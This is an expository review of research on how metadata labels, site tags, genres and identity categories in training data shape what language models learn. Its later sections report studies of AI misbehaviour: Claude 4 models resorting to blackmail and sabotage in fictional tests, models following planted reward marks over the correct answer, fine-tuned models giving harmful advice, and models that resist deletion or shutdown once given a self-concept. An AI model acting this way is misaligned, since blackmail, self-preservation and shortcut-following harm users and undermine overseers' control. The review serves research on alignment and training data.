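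Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of labels on the same text. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, with a label on 90% of the text. For one model, the label was the full web address, which can include a platform category, such as the subreddit name in a Reddit post's address. For another, it was a score for educational quality, and for a third, it was one of 576 combinations of topic and format, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article".

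Only the addresses sped up training. When each test question followed five solved examples, the model trained with addresses did as well after 60 billion tokens as the unlabeled model after 100 billion. Without the solved examples, the model trained with addresses scored only slightly higher (46.9% against 46.7%). Adding quality scores to the addresses lowered the five-example average from 47.8% to 46.1%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the groups a model infers from addresses may differ from those that researchers define.

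A label that doesn't speed up training can still affect what a model writes. Fan and colleagues exaggerated a label's effect by adjusting the score of each possible next token:

adjusted score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

The setting γ multiplies a topic label's effect on a word's score. If the label raises the score from 1 to 3, setting γ to 2 raises it to 5. In one test, a model was given the labels "Fashion & Beauty" and "Personal Blog" and a sentence to continue about why Julius Caesar was assassinated. With γ at 2, the continuation gave Caesar's "taste in makeup" as the reason, and with γ at 4, it said that he "wore too much jewelry". These continuations show that the model had learned what the labels meant.

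In November 2025, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found in a follow-up study, *Beyond URLs*, that quality scores could speed up training after all. They point out that the earlier scores were very coarse. The dataset rates pages from 0 to 5, but it rounds the ratings and keeps only pages that score at least 3, so the only possible labels were 3, 4 and 5. The follow-up used the unrounded ratings multiplied by ten, which ranged from about 25 to 50. It also replaced the 576 combinations of topic and format with free-form descriptions written by a language model.

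The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, with five solved examples before each question. Ordinary training scored 46.7%.

| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Quality, 3 levels | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Quality, about 26 levels | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, free descriptions | 47.3% | 47.3% |

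When the finer quality scores came before the text, the model again needed 60 billion tokens to match 100 billion tokens of ordinary training. The finer topic labels saved about 20 billion tokens.

How fine-grained a label is explains why two versions of the same label had different effects, but it can't explain all the results. The 26 quality levels helped even though the 576 combinations, which are much finer, didn't, so what a label distinguishes must matter too. The differences are also small, and Fan and colleagues averaged three runs only for the labels that beat ordinary training, so the baseline is less certain than the scores above it.

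### What the probes found

In the follow-up study, Fan and colleagues also trained probes to predict a document's topic, quality and author, using the models' activations from no later than its 100th token. The author test used 2,157 articles by 13 Guardian writers. The probes worked better on the models trained with labels than on the model from ordinary training, even though the test documents carried no labels.

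The author test is the most convincing because none of the labels named an author. Models trained with web addresses or free topic descriptions did best on it. The topic and quality tests are less independent because their probes used categories from the same schemes as some of the training labels. These probes were also small neural networks, which can predict a category by combining scattered information even if the model doesn't represent it as a single concept.

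Labels may only help a small model learn distinctions that a better model would learn without them. As a check, Fan and colleagues ran their topic and quality probes on Qwen2.5 models, which they hadn't trained. A Qwen2.5 model of about the same size scored higher than their own model trained with addresses, and a larger one scored higher still.

Fan and colleagues also got part of the benefit by putting the same five new, meaningless tokens before every document, which gave the model an average of 47.1%. The model's attention to these tokens (how heavily it drew on each one) differed between good and bad documents, but not clearly between topics or formats. It had learned to distinguish something like quality without a label for it, although the researchers had to supply the good and bad documents to discover this.

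The best evidence that a scheme can redirect what a model learns comes from an experiment in which Fan and colleagues placed the quality score after the text, so that the model had to predict it. A model trained with 26 quality levels became very accurate at predicting them. Compared with a model trained with three levels, it did slightly better on the probe for quality but worse on the probe for topic. Fan and colleagues think it focused too much on the scores. Both models were trained on the same documents, so the number of quality levels seems to have affected how well they represented topic.

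### When labels make recognition harder

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested labels on artificial languages, where they knew exactly what each label meant. Each sentence began as one symbol and grew into a string through five rounds of replacement. Each round used one of two sets of rules, so there were 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. Each label showed which set was used in some or all of the rounds. Half of the training sentences had labels.

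They then gave the models the beginning of a sentence, without a label, and checked whether the models could complete it grammatically. The table shows the share of correct completions.

| Rounds described by the training label | First 5 symbols given | First 10 | First 25 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
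| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Models trained with detailed labels almost always failed when given only five symbols, apparently because the labels had allowed them to rely less on early clues about which grammar they were processing. After five symbols, a probe could identify the grammar from the activations of the model trained without labels, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained with detailed labels. This gap had largely disappeared by 50 or 100 symbols.

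This helps explain why web addresses improved Fan and colleagues' results only when the prompt included five solved examples, which gave the model more information about the kind of document it was processing. It may also explain why Fan and colleagues found a benefit from labels using probes that could draw on up to 100 tokens, while Higuchi and colleagues found harm after five symbols.

The artificial languages exaggerate the problem in one respect, because their labels specify exactly how a sentence was generated, while a tag such as "Economics" gives little information about how a post will continue. Still, the result is a warning for anyone looking for inherited categories. A model trained with tags could capture a lot about "Economics" posts when given the tag, yet be worse than one trained without tags at recognizing such a post from its first few words.

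### A mark that controls the answer

Labels can have a much stronger effect in fine-tuning. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice commonsense questions. In every training question, "(Reward: 5)" appeared next to the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" next to the others. A model could therefore get every training answer right either by solving the problem or by picking the option marked 5.

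To find out which the models had learned, Jia and Wu moved the high mark to a wrong option. The models chose that option on 97% to 100% of the questions, compared with only 12% to 16% for models fine-tuned on the same task without marks. But when Jia and Wu removed the marks, the models trained with them still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly on average. A developer who tested these models only on unmarked questions would not notice how much they relied on the mark.

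When Jia and Wu replaced the word "Reward" with the nonsense word "Florp" in training, the models still followed the mark to a wrong option at least 99% of the time. They also told two models to ignore the marks, but the models followed them on 97% and 100% of the questions.

One of the models, trained with "Reward", also followed marks it hadn't seen in training. It chose a wrong option on 91.3% of the questions when that option had a high star rating and on 80.0% when it was labeled "Quality: High". The model seems to have a concept of a favorable rating, because it extended what it had learned about "Reward" to these other marks.

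The meaning of the mark had some influence on which option this model picked. When Jia and Wu changed only the word in the mark, the model followed "Reward" and similar words most often, "Florp" and "Temperature" less often, and "Cost" least. The wording wouldn't have mattered if the model were simply picking whichever option had a different mark from the rest. The ranking of the words varied between models.

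These results concern fine-tuning on at most 8,000 questions, not pretraining on trillions of tokens. The mark controlled the models' answers, but Jia and Wu didn't measure internal representations, so we don't know whether it changed the models' concepts of a good or correct answer. In one test, a "Correct answer" tag usually outweighed the reward mark, so the models hadn't simply come to treat the two as the same.

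The effect also depends on how reliable the mark is. On a set of science questions, one model followed a misleading mark 94.6% of the time when the mark had always been right in training, but 5.3% of the time when it had been right only half the time. Forum votes are much less reliable than a mark that is always right, so leaving vote counts in ordinary training text should have a weaker effect. The risk is greater if the votes also determine which answer counts as correct, as could happen when a reward model is trained on Reddit data.

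### Categories that researchers build to choose data

A category can determine how much text of each kind a model is trained on, even if the model never sees the category's name. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, created WebOrganizer, the system of 24 topics and 24 formats that Fan and colleagues used as labels. They developed the categories by reviewing existing schemes, including a web directory compiled by volunteers, Google's advertising categories and Wikipedia's classification. They then revised them by having a language model sort sample pages and checking the results.

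Some of the boundaries were practical. Mathematics went under "Science & Technology" because there was too little of it for a separate topic, and cooking recipes went under tutorials. Comment sections and discussion forums became one category because language models had trouble telling them apart. The size of a census sheet limited the first official list of diseases in a similar way.

Wettig and colleagues used a small classifier to sort 200 billion tokens of web text into categories. They then trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures of these categories to predict which mixture would do best on two benchmarks. The best mixture for MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects, contained much more science and technology. For HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, the best mixture had more tutorials and more pages about hobbies and fashion.

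A 1-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture chosen for both tests averaged 54.6% on nine benchmarks, compared with 51.6% for one trained on a random sample of the same text. The categories therefore help predict which pages will be useful, but this doesn't mean the model learns them as concepts.

Wettig and colleagues also found that quality filters implicitly select for certain categories. FineWeb-Edu, a filter for educational value, raised the average from 51.6% to 54.2%. The researchers then copied only the proportions of topics and formats that this filter produced, and picked pages at random within each category. This gave 53.8%, or 84% of the improvement, which suggests that most of the filter's benefit came from the mix of categories rather than from picking better pages within them.

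By contrast, only 35% of the improvement from the *DataComp-LM* filter came from its mixture of categories. That mixture had by far the most comment sections and creative writing of those compared. One might expect this from a filter trained partly on top-voted Reddit answers, but Wettig and colleagues didn't test whether the votes caused it.

Wettig and colleagues used a language model to turn each page into a list of numbers, then used those lists to group similar pages into 24 clusters. The clusters overlapped considerably with the researchers' topic categories (a score of 0.46, where 1 would be a perfect match) but much less with their format categories (0.13). Using 576 clusters barely changed this. The topics seem to follow divisions already prominent in the text, while the formats depend more on the choices of the people who defined them. However, a different way of representing the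 pages might make formats more prominent. Wettig and colleagues say that there are many valid ways to classify the web and that theirs isn't a "ground truth".

Castillo and colleagues built their labels from 65,536 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on one of Google's Gemma models, rather than from a human list of topics. They had a language model help remove the poor features and grouped many of the rest into 844 labels. During pretraining, their own model received the labels for each short stretch of text through a separate channel. These labels steered the finished model more strongly than prompts or changes to activations steered comparable open models. Categories don't have to come from a website to influence a model strongly, although Gemma may have learned some of these features from how websites sort their text.

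### Two tag schemes for the same text

Existing studies have come close to testing whether a model inherits a scheme's categories. Gao and colleagues trained models on the same text labeled with either web addresses or topics, but compared them only on benchmarks. Fan and colleagues also used probes, but these measured how easily a category could be read from the model's representations, not where the boundaries between the model's own categories lie.

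A more decisive experiment would train models on the same text with two rival tag schemes. The text should come from a source where people don't choose tags, such as transcribed conversations, so that tags haven't influenced the wording. Both schemes would put questions about prices under "Economics" and questions about table manners under "Etiquette". Questions about sharing costs fairly, such as how to split a restaurant bill, would go under "Economics" in one scheme and "Etiquette" in the other. Some other questions would also switch tags, so that each tag is equally common in both schemes.

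Researchers would train several models on each scheme, plus some with no tags. They would remove the tags for the last part of training, as Gao and colleagues did, and test all the models without them. Suppose that in models trained on the first scheme, the activations for bill-splitting questions have an average similarity of 0.62 to those for prices and 0.50 to those for manners. In models trained on the second, the figures are 0.52 and 0.60. Bill-splitting questions are then closer to prices by 0.12 under the first scheme and closer to manners by 0.08 under the second, a total shift of 0.20. If models trained on the same scheme with different random starting weights vary by only 0.03, the tags have moved the boundary.

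The researchers should also check whether models trained on the first scheme more often apply an invented rule about prices to splitting a bill. If so, those models have fully inherited a category. If all the models have the same category boundary as models trained without tags, the structure of the text matters more than the scheme.

Some of the models should get random strings in place of the tag names. If their boundaries move as far as they do with the real names, the grouping alone is enough to change a concept. If only the real names have an effect, it probably comes from what the model had already learned about the words "Economics" and "Etiquette". The tests should include both short and long questions, since Higuchi and colleagues found that labels can have opposite effects on the two.

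This experiment would measure only how tags affect a model that reads them, not how they change what people write.

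## Do genres become concepts?

A genre is a kind of text that people recognize by its purpose and form, such as a review, a news report or a romance. People sorted texts into genres long before the web, so a model could learn genres from the writing itself. But many sites now label individual texts by genre, and some divide genres far more finely than a bookshop would.

### Tags on a fan fiction archive

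Archive of Our Own (AO3), a volunteer-run site for fan fiction, has one of the most detailed schemes. Writers choose a rating from a fixed list, but they can describe a story's relationships, plot and mood in tags they write themselves. Volunteers called tag wranglers link tags that mean the same thing to one standard tag. Suppose three writers use the tags "Enemies to Lovers", "enemies-2-lovers" and "they hate each other until they don't". If the volunteers link the last two to the first, a reader who searches for "Enemies to Lovers" will find all three stories. Each story's page still shows the tag its writer typed.

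These categories come mostly from what people have already written, whereas a forum sets its menu of categories before people post. The categories also influence writers, because the site suggests standard tags as they type, and some may plan stories to fit popular tags.

A model trained on the three pages would encounter three different tags. If it came to represent them alike, it might simply have inferred what they mean, as the volunteers did. The evidence of inheritance would be better if the model reproduced the volunteers' more arbitrary decisions, such as separating two tags that most readers would consider the same. It could learn those decisions only if its training text included pages that list which tags are linked.

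People who ask chatbots for fiction often write requests that resemble tag searches. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied 573,453 English conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, drawn from WildChat. About 34% included a request for fiction, and about half of those were for fan fiction. The most active 2% of users who requested fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and counting only one conversation per user lowers the share of fiction from 34% to 7.1%.

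One user asked a language model for a scene from the video game *Persona 4* in which the characters Naoto and Kanji are evil and devoted to each other. Gupta and colleagues compare this to searching a fan fiction site for the couple's names and "Evil", except that the user could also ask the model for new outfits. In their view, tags record a story's large choices, such as who falls in love, and many readers are happy to let a model make the small ones.

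This interpretation comes from reading the prompts, which the researchers didn't compare with AO3's tags. It is reasonable evidence that some heavy users think of stories as combinations of elements, but little evidence of how models organize stories. GPT-4 set the scene in the right food court, so it had learned about the game, but it could have followed the user's list without having a concept of that kind of story. It could also have learned about these plots from untagged reviews and fan discussions.

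### Reading genre from activations

In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a passage's genre can be predicted from the activations of Mistral-7B, an open model. They had a chat version of the model write texts from 669 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo divided these texts into passages and labeled each one as instructions, explanation, speech, narrative or code, and people removed passages with wrong labels. The researchers then averaged Mistral's activations over each passage and trained probes to predict the label from these averages.

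They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose a probe labels 50 passages as narrative, 40 of them correctly, and there are 80 narratives in all. Its precision is 40/50 = 0.8, its recall is 40/80 = 0.5, and its F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62. The researchers averaged the F1 scores across genres, so a rare genre counted as much as a common one.

The best probe score was 0.98 on the first set of texts and 0.71 on CORE, an existing collection of web texts that the researchers sorted into eight broader classes. The first set was probably easier because the model had written its texts to order, and because some of its genres, such as code and speeches, look very different from each other.

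As a control, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues trained the same probes on a copy of Mistral with random weights, where a probe might still predict the genre from vocabulary alone. The probes did better on the trained model, which the researchers take to mean that the probes weren't relying on spurious correlations.

That conclusion is too strong. The control shows that training made the labels easier to read from the activations, but training also teaches a model to recognize topics and websites. Two of the eight CORE classes are "news report" and "sports report", and a probe could tell many of these texts apart just by recognizing sport. When the researchers plotted the CORE texts using a separate model, the eight classes overlapped so much that they were hard to distinguish. The web formats that Wettig and colleagues defined also matched automatic clusters poorly, so a model may not divide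 texts into genres where researchers do.

### When a genre is also a website

Labeling thousands of texts by genre is slow, so researchers often take each genre from a source that contains little else. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina, 2024) uses a collection built this way, which includes reviews from Amazon and texts from Stack Exchange. Such labels are quick to produce and mostly right, but they make it hard to tell a genre from a website. Amazon reviewers write about things they have bought, for other shoppers, in a form that Amazon designed. A probe that separates their texts from Stack Exchange posts may be detecting a feature for reviews or a feature for Amazon.

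As one precaution against this, the researchers gave the models 1,000-character excerpts from random places in each text, because Stack Exchange documents begin with a question. People could still identify the topic and genre of such excerpts about 90% of the time.

The experiment tested whether models confuse genre with topic. Each model received a few labeled examples from two genres, with no explanation of what the genres were, and had to classify new texts. Some examples shared a topic with the new texts, such as sport, and others were on unrelated topics. Guessing would score 50%.

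| Model | Examples on the same topic | Examples on other topics | Other topics, with instructions to judge by style and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 68.8% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4% | 75.6% | 82.0% |

These models, now about two years old, relied partly on topic when they had to infer a category from examples. They may still have had a concept of a review, since nobody told them to look for reviews.

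Roussinov and colleagues varied the topic but kept the website the same. Testing whether a probe relies on features of the site would require reviews from other sources and Amazon texts that aren't reviews. If the probe labeled 85% of newspaper book reviews as reviews but only 10% of Amazon's product descriptions, it would be detecting something close to the genre. If the figures were 20% and 75%, it would be detecting text from Amazon.

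The second result would not show where the mistake came from. The model might have a good concept of reviews that the probe missed because all the probe's examples came from one shop. Or the model might represent reviews as the sort of thing people write on Amazon, as the inheritance view predicts. To find out, researchers could give the model the opening of a newspaper's theater review and see whether it predicts remarks about price, delivery and stars more often than newspaper critics make them.

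### A model with novels and a model without

Another approach is to vary whether the training data includes a genre, instead of using probes. Roland and So (2026) did this in *Generative AI & Fictionality* with BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. They trained one version on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and another on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia plus 500 million words of novels.

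Roland and So then hid words in Wikipedia articles that neither version had been trained on. The version trained only on Wikipedia predicted 65% of the words correctly, compared with 63% for the version also trained on novels. But the version with novels did consistently better on a couple of dozen words, including "you", "she", "them", "know", "want", "could" and "something", and especially badly on some names, such as "Michelle". They conclude that it learned from the novels to follow people through a text and to represent how they reason about what might happen.

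On novels that neither version had seen, the version trained with novels scored 66% and the other 54%. Its average loss was 1.66, compared with 2.38 for the other, so it typically gave the right word about twice as much probability. Roland and So also picked out the 50 passages, each by a different author, where training with novels had helped most. All of them had more than one character, and nearly all came at a turning point in the story.

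What the model learned from novels also helped it predict Wikipedia text, though perhaps mainly where that text resembles a novel. For example, "wouldn't", one of the words it predicted better, appeared only inside quotation marks in the Wikipedia test passages.

The comparison has other limits. The version with novels was trained on a quarter less Wikipedia text, which could explain why it got worse at names. All the novels came from Smashwords, a self-publishing site, so the measured effect of fiction partly reflects what people publish there. This version of BERT is also small by current standards. It has about 110 million parameters and was trained on 2 billion words, while current models are trained on trillions. A large model might learn just as much about "you" and "want" from forum conversations, without any novels.

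### Stories about AI

Stories about AI may be the most important genre for a model's values. A model that has learned from fiction how AIs behave may act like them when it plays the assistant.

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. Most of their safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, in which they didn't use tools or act on their own. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model in an unfamiliar situation treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and does what it expects an AI in such a story to do, which helps explain the blackmail. In another test, where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the safety training had attached good behavior partly to the character called Claude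 rather than to AIs in general.

To change the model's expectations, the researchers trained it on invented stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution. The model then behaved better in the tests, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations. A later set of about 12,000 stories described an AI's inner life as well as its actions as it set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to the other training documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The best result came from a large set of documents about the constitution that emphasized positive stories, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

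The stories clearly helped, but Kutasov and colleagues don't know which of the stories' qualities mattered. Any stories about kind AIs might have worked just as well. The results also don't show that science fiction caused the original problem, because nobody trained a version of Claude without it.

The closest experiment to that is in *Alignment Pretraining*, which compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text without documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For the other two, the researchers added millions of invented documents to ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. These showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations and asked whether, as an AI, it would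 choose a good option or a bad one. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any fine-tuning.

| Training text | Situations covered by the invented documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

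The good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations that the documents didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is more mixed. A model that guessed would choose the bad option 50% of the time, so a model at 51% may be confused about what AIs do instead of expecting them to misbehave. After fine-tuning, this model chose the bad option less often than the one trained on ordinary text. But when the researchers added bad examples only in a short final stage of pretraining, the rate rose to 73.5%, which is hard to explain by guessing.

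These results are more about a subject, AI, than about a genre. The invented documents included research papers, news articles and lecture transcripts as well as science fiction, and the filter removed serious writing about AI along with the stories. A model might learn from safety researchers' warnings, as easily as from films, to expect AI to behave badly.

Fiction on its own did much worse than the researchers' other documents. One set was classic novels rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. The researchers suggest that most of the text in such stories is plot and scenery, and that a small model may be unable to apply a lesson from a gentle story to a dangerous situation. Their more successful documents were also much more similar to the test questions.

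That last explanation can't be complete, since the stories Kutasov and colleagues used weren't close to their tests either. But those stories explained the AI's reasons, and Claude is a more capable model. The two results are compatible if a model learns how AIs behave from a story only when the AI's decisions are prominent and the model can generalize from them.

### Which characters does a model resemble?

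*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that stories about people, not just stories about AI, can change how an AI assistant behaves. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the person seeking help insults the helper, who then gives subtly harmful advice. Afterward, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary chats in which the user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the chats with insults.

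Another experiment tested which characters the model learns from. In half of the stories, a helpful character started talking about bees when someone said not to do something. In the other half, a dismissive character talked about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. When users told the trained model not to do something, it followed the helpful character's habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10% of the time. When the researchers instructed the model to be dismissive, the pattern reversed.

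This is good evidence of a concept in the sense used here, because the model inferred something new about itself from its resemblance to other members of a group. The group was something like "helpful characters", and it included humans. What a model learns about itself therefore doesn't come only from AI stories.

The group can also have features that nobody intended. In another test, the stories were identical except for the name of a university on objects such as cups and sweatshirts. The model picked up the habits of characters linked to Yale, MIT and similar universities 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for characters linked to less prestigious ones. *Story Imprinting* interprets this as a sign that the model represents the assistant as similar to people from elite universities. Deference to prestige is another possible explanation, though earlier work found that a source's credibility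 had little effect on what models came to believe.

### What does a model mean by "I"?

Stories about AI usually give the AI a humanlike self that fears being switched off as a person fears death. According to *The Artificial Self*, human concepts such as self, intent and agent often don't fit AIs. A person has one body and one continuous stream of memory, whereas a model can run in thousands of conversations at once, and a user can rewind any of them. Whether deleting a model's weights counts as a death depends on the model's concept of itself.

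Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested how much this matters. They fine-tuned five open models separately on each of five definitions of "I", using 1,200 short dialogues per definition. The dialogues stated what the model was and when it would end, but expressed no wishes or value judgments. They then asked each fine-tuned model whether it would approve various changes to itself. The table shows how much more often it rejected the change that would end whatever it had learned to call "I".

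| What "I" means | Change that would end it | Increase in rejections |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Deleting every copy of them | 45 points |
| The running process | Stopping it and starting another | 52 points |
| The model family | Retiring the whole series | 27 points |
| The model's goal | Replacing the goal | 8 points |
| Its preferences | Replacing the preferences | 24 points |

Rejections fell in 14 of the 20 combinations in which the change affected something other than the model's "I", so the models didn't become more resistant to change in general.

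The definition also changed models' answers about copies. Before training, they almost never said that an identical copy running elsewhere was them. Models that identified with their weights said so 70% of the time. These models approved of being shut down and replaced 74% of the time when the replacement was an identical copy, and 18% when it was an unrelated model.

The training dialogues never said that ending is bad. The models must have already learned that idea, most likely from human writing, in which people nearly always try to stay alive. Combined with a new definition of "I", it produced preferences that nobody had taught them. Hao and Ho used hypothetical questions with set answers, so we don't know whether the models would act on these preferences. But a few hundred pages of plain definitions were enough to shift the models' preferences, which suggests that the self a model learns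 from stories isn't fixed.

A self-concept can also last without making sense. *Incoherent ai identities can also be stable* reports follow-up experiments to *The Artificial Self* in which models given a self-contradictory identity in their instructions could keep preferring it even when offered a coherent one. The pattern was weaker but still present in more capable models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. A human idea of the self could therefore persist in a model even if it fits the model badly.

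## Do identity labels become fixed kinds of people?

Facebook originally offered users two genders. In February 2014 it added a "custom" setting with 56 more options, including "agender", "genderqueer" and "non-binary", and by February 2015 users of the US English version could type in any label they liked. *Programming violence under a progressive surface* (Bivens, 2016) describes querying Facebook's database to see what it stored for people who chose a custom gender.

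Facebook's database had only three values for gender: 1 for female, 2 for male and 0 for undefined. Users who chose a custom gender also had to choose a pronoun, and the stored gender depended on it. Someone who picked "gender questioning" and "she" became "female" in the database. For users who picked "they", the queries returned no gender, which left those users in a residual category. New users still had to choose male or female to sign up. Bivens argues that Facebook kept the binary partly because advertisers wanted it, but the queries are good evidence only of what Facebook stored, not of its reasons.

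A website can therefore sort the same people by two schemes. A language model trained on profile pages could learn from the long list of labels but not from the three numbers, which aren't in the text. The numbers could affect the model only indirectly, for example if advertisers wrote different copy for users stored as male and as female. Even so, a model learns little from the visible labels alone. It learns about a group mostly from what people write about the group and its members.

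A language model treats an identity label as a fixed kind of person if it predicts the same traits for everyone with that label, whatever else the text says about them. Researchers have tested this in several ways, with mixed results.

### Generic statements and context

People often describe groups with generic statements, such as "airplanes are fast" or "men are childish", which make a claim about a whole category without saying how many of its members it applies to. Most people who accept that airplanes are fast also know that this holds for red airplanes but not for broken ones. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) tested whether language models make the same kind of distinction.

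They used 199 pairs, each made up of a category and a feature. Fifty came from a study in which people listed the properties of objects, such as lemons being yellow. Another 34 were stereotypes about nationalities, such as Japanese people being hardworking, and 16 were stereotypes about men and women. The remaining 99 used features the models tended to produce for these categories.

To score a pair, Mun and colleagues gave a model the start of a sentence and compared the probability of the feature with that of the most likely next token:

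score = ln P(feature) − ln P(most likely token)

If "fast" has a probability of 0.10 after "Airplanes are" and the most likely token has 0.40, the score is ln(0.10 / 0.40) = −1.39. The score reaches its maximum of 0 when the feature is the most likely token.

The score should rise when the context makes the feature more likely, stay about the same when the context is irrelevant, and fall when the context makes the feature unlikely, with the largest drop when the context contradicts the feature. The researchers checked this ordering in ten Pythia models (14 million to 12 billion parameters) and two Olmo 3 models (7 and 32 billion).

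| Sentence that should score higher | Sentence that should score lower | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes with strong engines are fast | Airplanes are fast | 81.9% in the smallest model, about 50% in the largest |
| Airplanes are fast (or about equal) | Red airplanes are fast | 71.4% in the smallest model, up to 95.5% in larger ones |
| Red airplanes are fast | Airplanes with broken engines are fast | 45% to 58% at all sizes |
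| Airplanes with broken engines are fast | Slow airplanes are fast | 10% to 24% at all sizes |

Guessing would score 50%. Larger models more reliably kept the plain statement at least as likely as its irrelevant variations, but a helpful context no longer made the feature more likely. Mun and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize the plain statement more strongly. If so, a larger model could apply "Japanese people are hardworking" more as a general rule and respond less to whether a particular description supports it. The pair "Japanese people" and "hardworking" was among the three lowest-scoring pairs in both model families.

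The scores may exaggerate the problem. "Airplanes with strong engines are" can also continue with "expensive" or "loud", so a model that has learned more about engines might spread its probability over more words. The poor results in the last row may have a similar explanation. A contradicting context uses the feature's opposite, as in the test sentence "Unintelligent pigs are intelligent". A word such as "slow" often appears near "fast", so it could make "fast" more likely despite contradicting it. As a check, the researchers had another language model judge the models' free-form text in each context. Its judgments ranked the comparisons in much the same order as the scores (a correlation of 0.88), so the pattern isn't only an artifact of single-word probabilities.

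Mun and colleagues then looked for an explanation in the training data. They sampled up to 4,000 excerpts for each pair and had a language model sort them by how they expressed the feature, for example by repeating the rule, describing an exception or giving a context in which the feature applies. For blueberries being rich in antioxidants, one of the worst-scoring pairs, 67% of the excerpts repeated the rule, compared with a median of 0.7%. For some of the best-scoring pairs, such as scissors being dangerous, 19% to 32% of the excerpts gave a context that supported the feature, compared with a median of 6%.

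These examples are suggestive, but the overall correlations were weak. Only two remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The pair's PMI correlated with the largest Pythia model's performance at 0.13, and the share of supporting contexts correlated with the larger Olmo model's performance at 0.16. Even the stronger correlation accounts for less than 3% of the variation in performance between pairs.

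### Training a model on invented groups

To isolate the effect of how people write about a group, Mun and colleagues invented two categories: "valins", who are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast. They added stories about valins and pezzdens to a collection of simple children's stories and trained models with 68 million parameters from scratch. The added stories expressed the two rules in a different way for each model.

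In models that learned from stories that only repeated the rules, the plain statement was at least as likely as its irrelevant variations in 90% of comparisons. But a helpful context, such as "valins with no money", made the feature more likely than the plain statement did in only 3%. When the feature in the stories depended on the circumstances, helpful context made it more likely in 62% of comparisons, but the plain statement was at least as likely as its irrelevant variations in only 35%. With stories about exceptions, that last figure was 17%. Models that learned from a mixture of all the story types did best overall, but they still got only 51% of the comparisons right.

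The difference also appears in stories the models wrote. When a model trained on repetition continued a story about a valin in a small house, it soon added that the valin was poor. A model trained on the full range of stories, arranged from easy to hard, introduced a valin called Nira, who was not poor and had a big, shiny car.

The 3% figure partly reflects how the score works. After thousands of repetitions of "valins are poor", "poor" is probably the most likely word after "The valins are", which already gives it the highest possible score, so no context could raise it. The result is still good evidence that repetition produces a strong default, but weaker evidence that the model can't use context. It is more informative to test whether context weakens the default when it should, and the models trained on repetition did nearly as well as the others on this test. In at least 80% of comparisons,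 they gave "poor" a lower score for valins with a lot of money than for short valins.

None of these stories came from a website with identity labels, but the experiment shows that a group's name doesn't determine how rigid a model's concept of the group is. Two sites with the same gender menu could affect a model's concept differently if users of one mostly made general claims about non-binary people and users of the other mostly wrote about their own lives.

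### Do the distances between groups match survey answers?

Survey answers provide a direct check on a model's concept of a group. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) compared answers from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, with the activations of Mistral-7B, the open model used in the genre experiments. The study covered 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29.

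Robbani first measured how differently each pair of groups answered Pew's questions, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one group's answers into the other's. Suppose half of one group chooses the first of three ordered options and half the second, while the other group splits evenly between the second and third. Moving every answer in the first group up one step makes the groups match, so the distance is 1. Robbani averaged this distance over up to 300 questions.

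Robbani then gave the model a short description of each group, such as a respondent's age and party, and measured the distances between the resulting activations. If young Democrats and old Republicans differ more in the survey than young and old Democrats do, the first pair should also be further apart in the model. Robbani tested this at 1,089 places in the model, mostly attention heads, the small components that move information from one token to another.

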